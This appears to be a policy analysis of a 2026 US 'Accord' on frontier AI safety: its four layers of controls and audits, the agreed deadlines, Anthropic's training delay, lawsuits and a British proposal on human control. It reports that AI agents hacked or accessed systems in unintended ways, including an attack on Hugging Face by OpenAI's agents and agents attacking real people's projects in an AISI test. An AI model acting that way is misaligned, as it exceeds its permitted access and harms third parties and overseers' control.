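The Accord is about a page long and calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company. It sets no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

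| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| 2 | An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
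| 4 | An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. They are also limited to assessing whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could pass by checking one in a thousand of its agents' records, if that was what it intended to do. The audit would be much more useful if the companies first agreed on what adequate controls are. They may reach such an agreement, since they promised to meet regularly to set standards.

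The Accord has no legal force and no stated penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The Accord's signatories and supporters read it differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Zuckerberg also called it a start. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, so those who call the Accord a start may want different next steps.

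The executives' calls for pacing helped prompt the meeting, but the Accord does not limit the speed of progress. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had been arguing. The recent incidents influenced its wording more than the executives' calls did. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases. Public opinion was another likely cause. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

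The Accord mostly relies on later correction. Under it, companies are asked to look for danger during training, before anyone has been hurt, which is real preparation. But nobody has to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it, and no audit result obliges a company to stop. Asked about enforcement, Trump said that if models were not used for good, "I believe we are going to nab them". Sacks similarly said that companies that neglected the problem would be punished under security laws. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

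The Accord is also weaker than a conditional commitment, because it doesn't specify any danger signs or what a company must do if one appears. Five of its six signatories had promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Accord's advantage is that it gives people inside and outside each company the job of noticing problems. At OpenAI, employees who had worried about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could only email executives. Under the Accord, the internal team reports to board members who are supposed to be independent of management, though the board members could still decide to carry on.

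Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders, according to The News International. That would address much of the problem if the agency could act on their findings. Congress seems unlikely to create such an agency soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. By that reasoning, Congress might never be ready to legislate, because further progress would keep making its proposals obsolete.

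The administration has since set up some oversight around the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It soon told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December deadlines show that a promise without legal force can become more specific when officials keep asking about it. The public will at least be able to see whether a company misses a deadline.

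### Outside evaluators and a six-week delay

Executives' statements have most clearly affected their own companies. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and committed Anthropic to doing so. By November, he could report that evaluators had begun work there. He also wrote that the Accord had advocated similar steps, but this overstates the similarity, since an auditor can assess a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

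Amodei thinks such actions spread through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This may well work for practices that attract staff and put little burden on a company. It seems less likely to work for a long delay, which would hurt a rival far more than losing a few recruits.

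On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and other labs don't have to wait. But the delay still gives Anthropic more time to work on the security and alignment of this particular model, which could make it noticeably safer.

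Another measure announced that day is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it produced a new model every four months, its newest model would be unavailable for that research about 12% of the time. The wait would only slightly slow the feedback from one model to the next, but it would give staff two weeks to find problems in a model before using it to help build its successor.

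Amodei wants a further law, based on five principles, that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of progress enough to rule out full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. The Accord partly covers audits and outside evaluators, though without legal force. The limits on speed are the hardest for a competing company to adopt on its own, and neither the Accord nor SB 53 contains anything like them.

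Amodei's proposal for coordination with China has advanced a little further. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei had called for coordination that month, but his essay probably had little to do with the hotline, because governments prepare state visits well in advance. A hotline could help in an emergency without requiring either country to agree to a limit.

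Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay cost it less than it would have cost a company with no other funding.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

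The suit asks a court to apply precaution where legislators have not. One serious obstacle is that private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. That requirement fits past harms much better than the risk of extinction. The leaders' statements could help show that the companies knew of a danger, but they do not show that the danger is real, and most of the leaders also said that careful development could reduce it.

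Four days later California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is an example of later correction through the courts, with an identifiable victim and a detailed record of what the agents did. Private lawyers had already filed a class action over the same attack. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53, the law that Wiener had narrowed to transparency, to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

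If warnings can be used against companies in court, executives have a reason to give fewer of them. Fewer warnings would be a loss, because insiders often see new dangers first. But securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By delaying its own share sale, OpenAI also delayed having to write such a document.

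### The British proposal

On the day Amodei announced the training delay, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

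The two announcements came too close together for either to have caused the other. Burnham's emphasis on control resembles that month's argument among executives about handing decisions to AI. But the British government also had its own source of evidence in AISI, which had spent the autumn investigating how agents in one of its tests came to attack real people's projects.

The compact would begin with principles, as the Accord does, but it could also bring in China, which is a member of the G20. China's participation would partly answer the objection that a country that restrains its own labs only helps its rivals, although members could still disagree about how to check compliance. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated British law on AI. Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, so any such law may have to wait until at least 2027.
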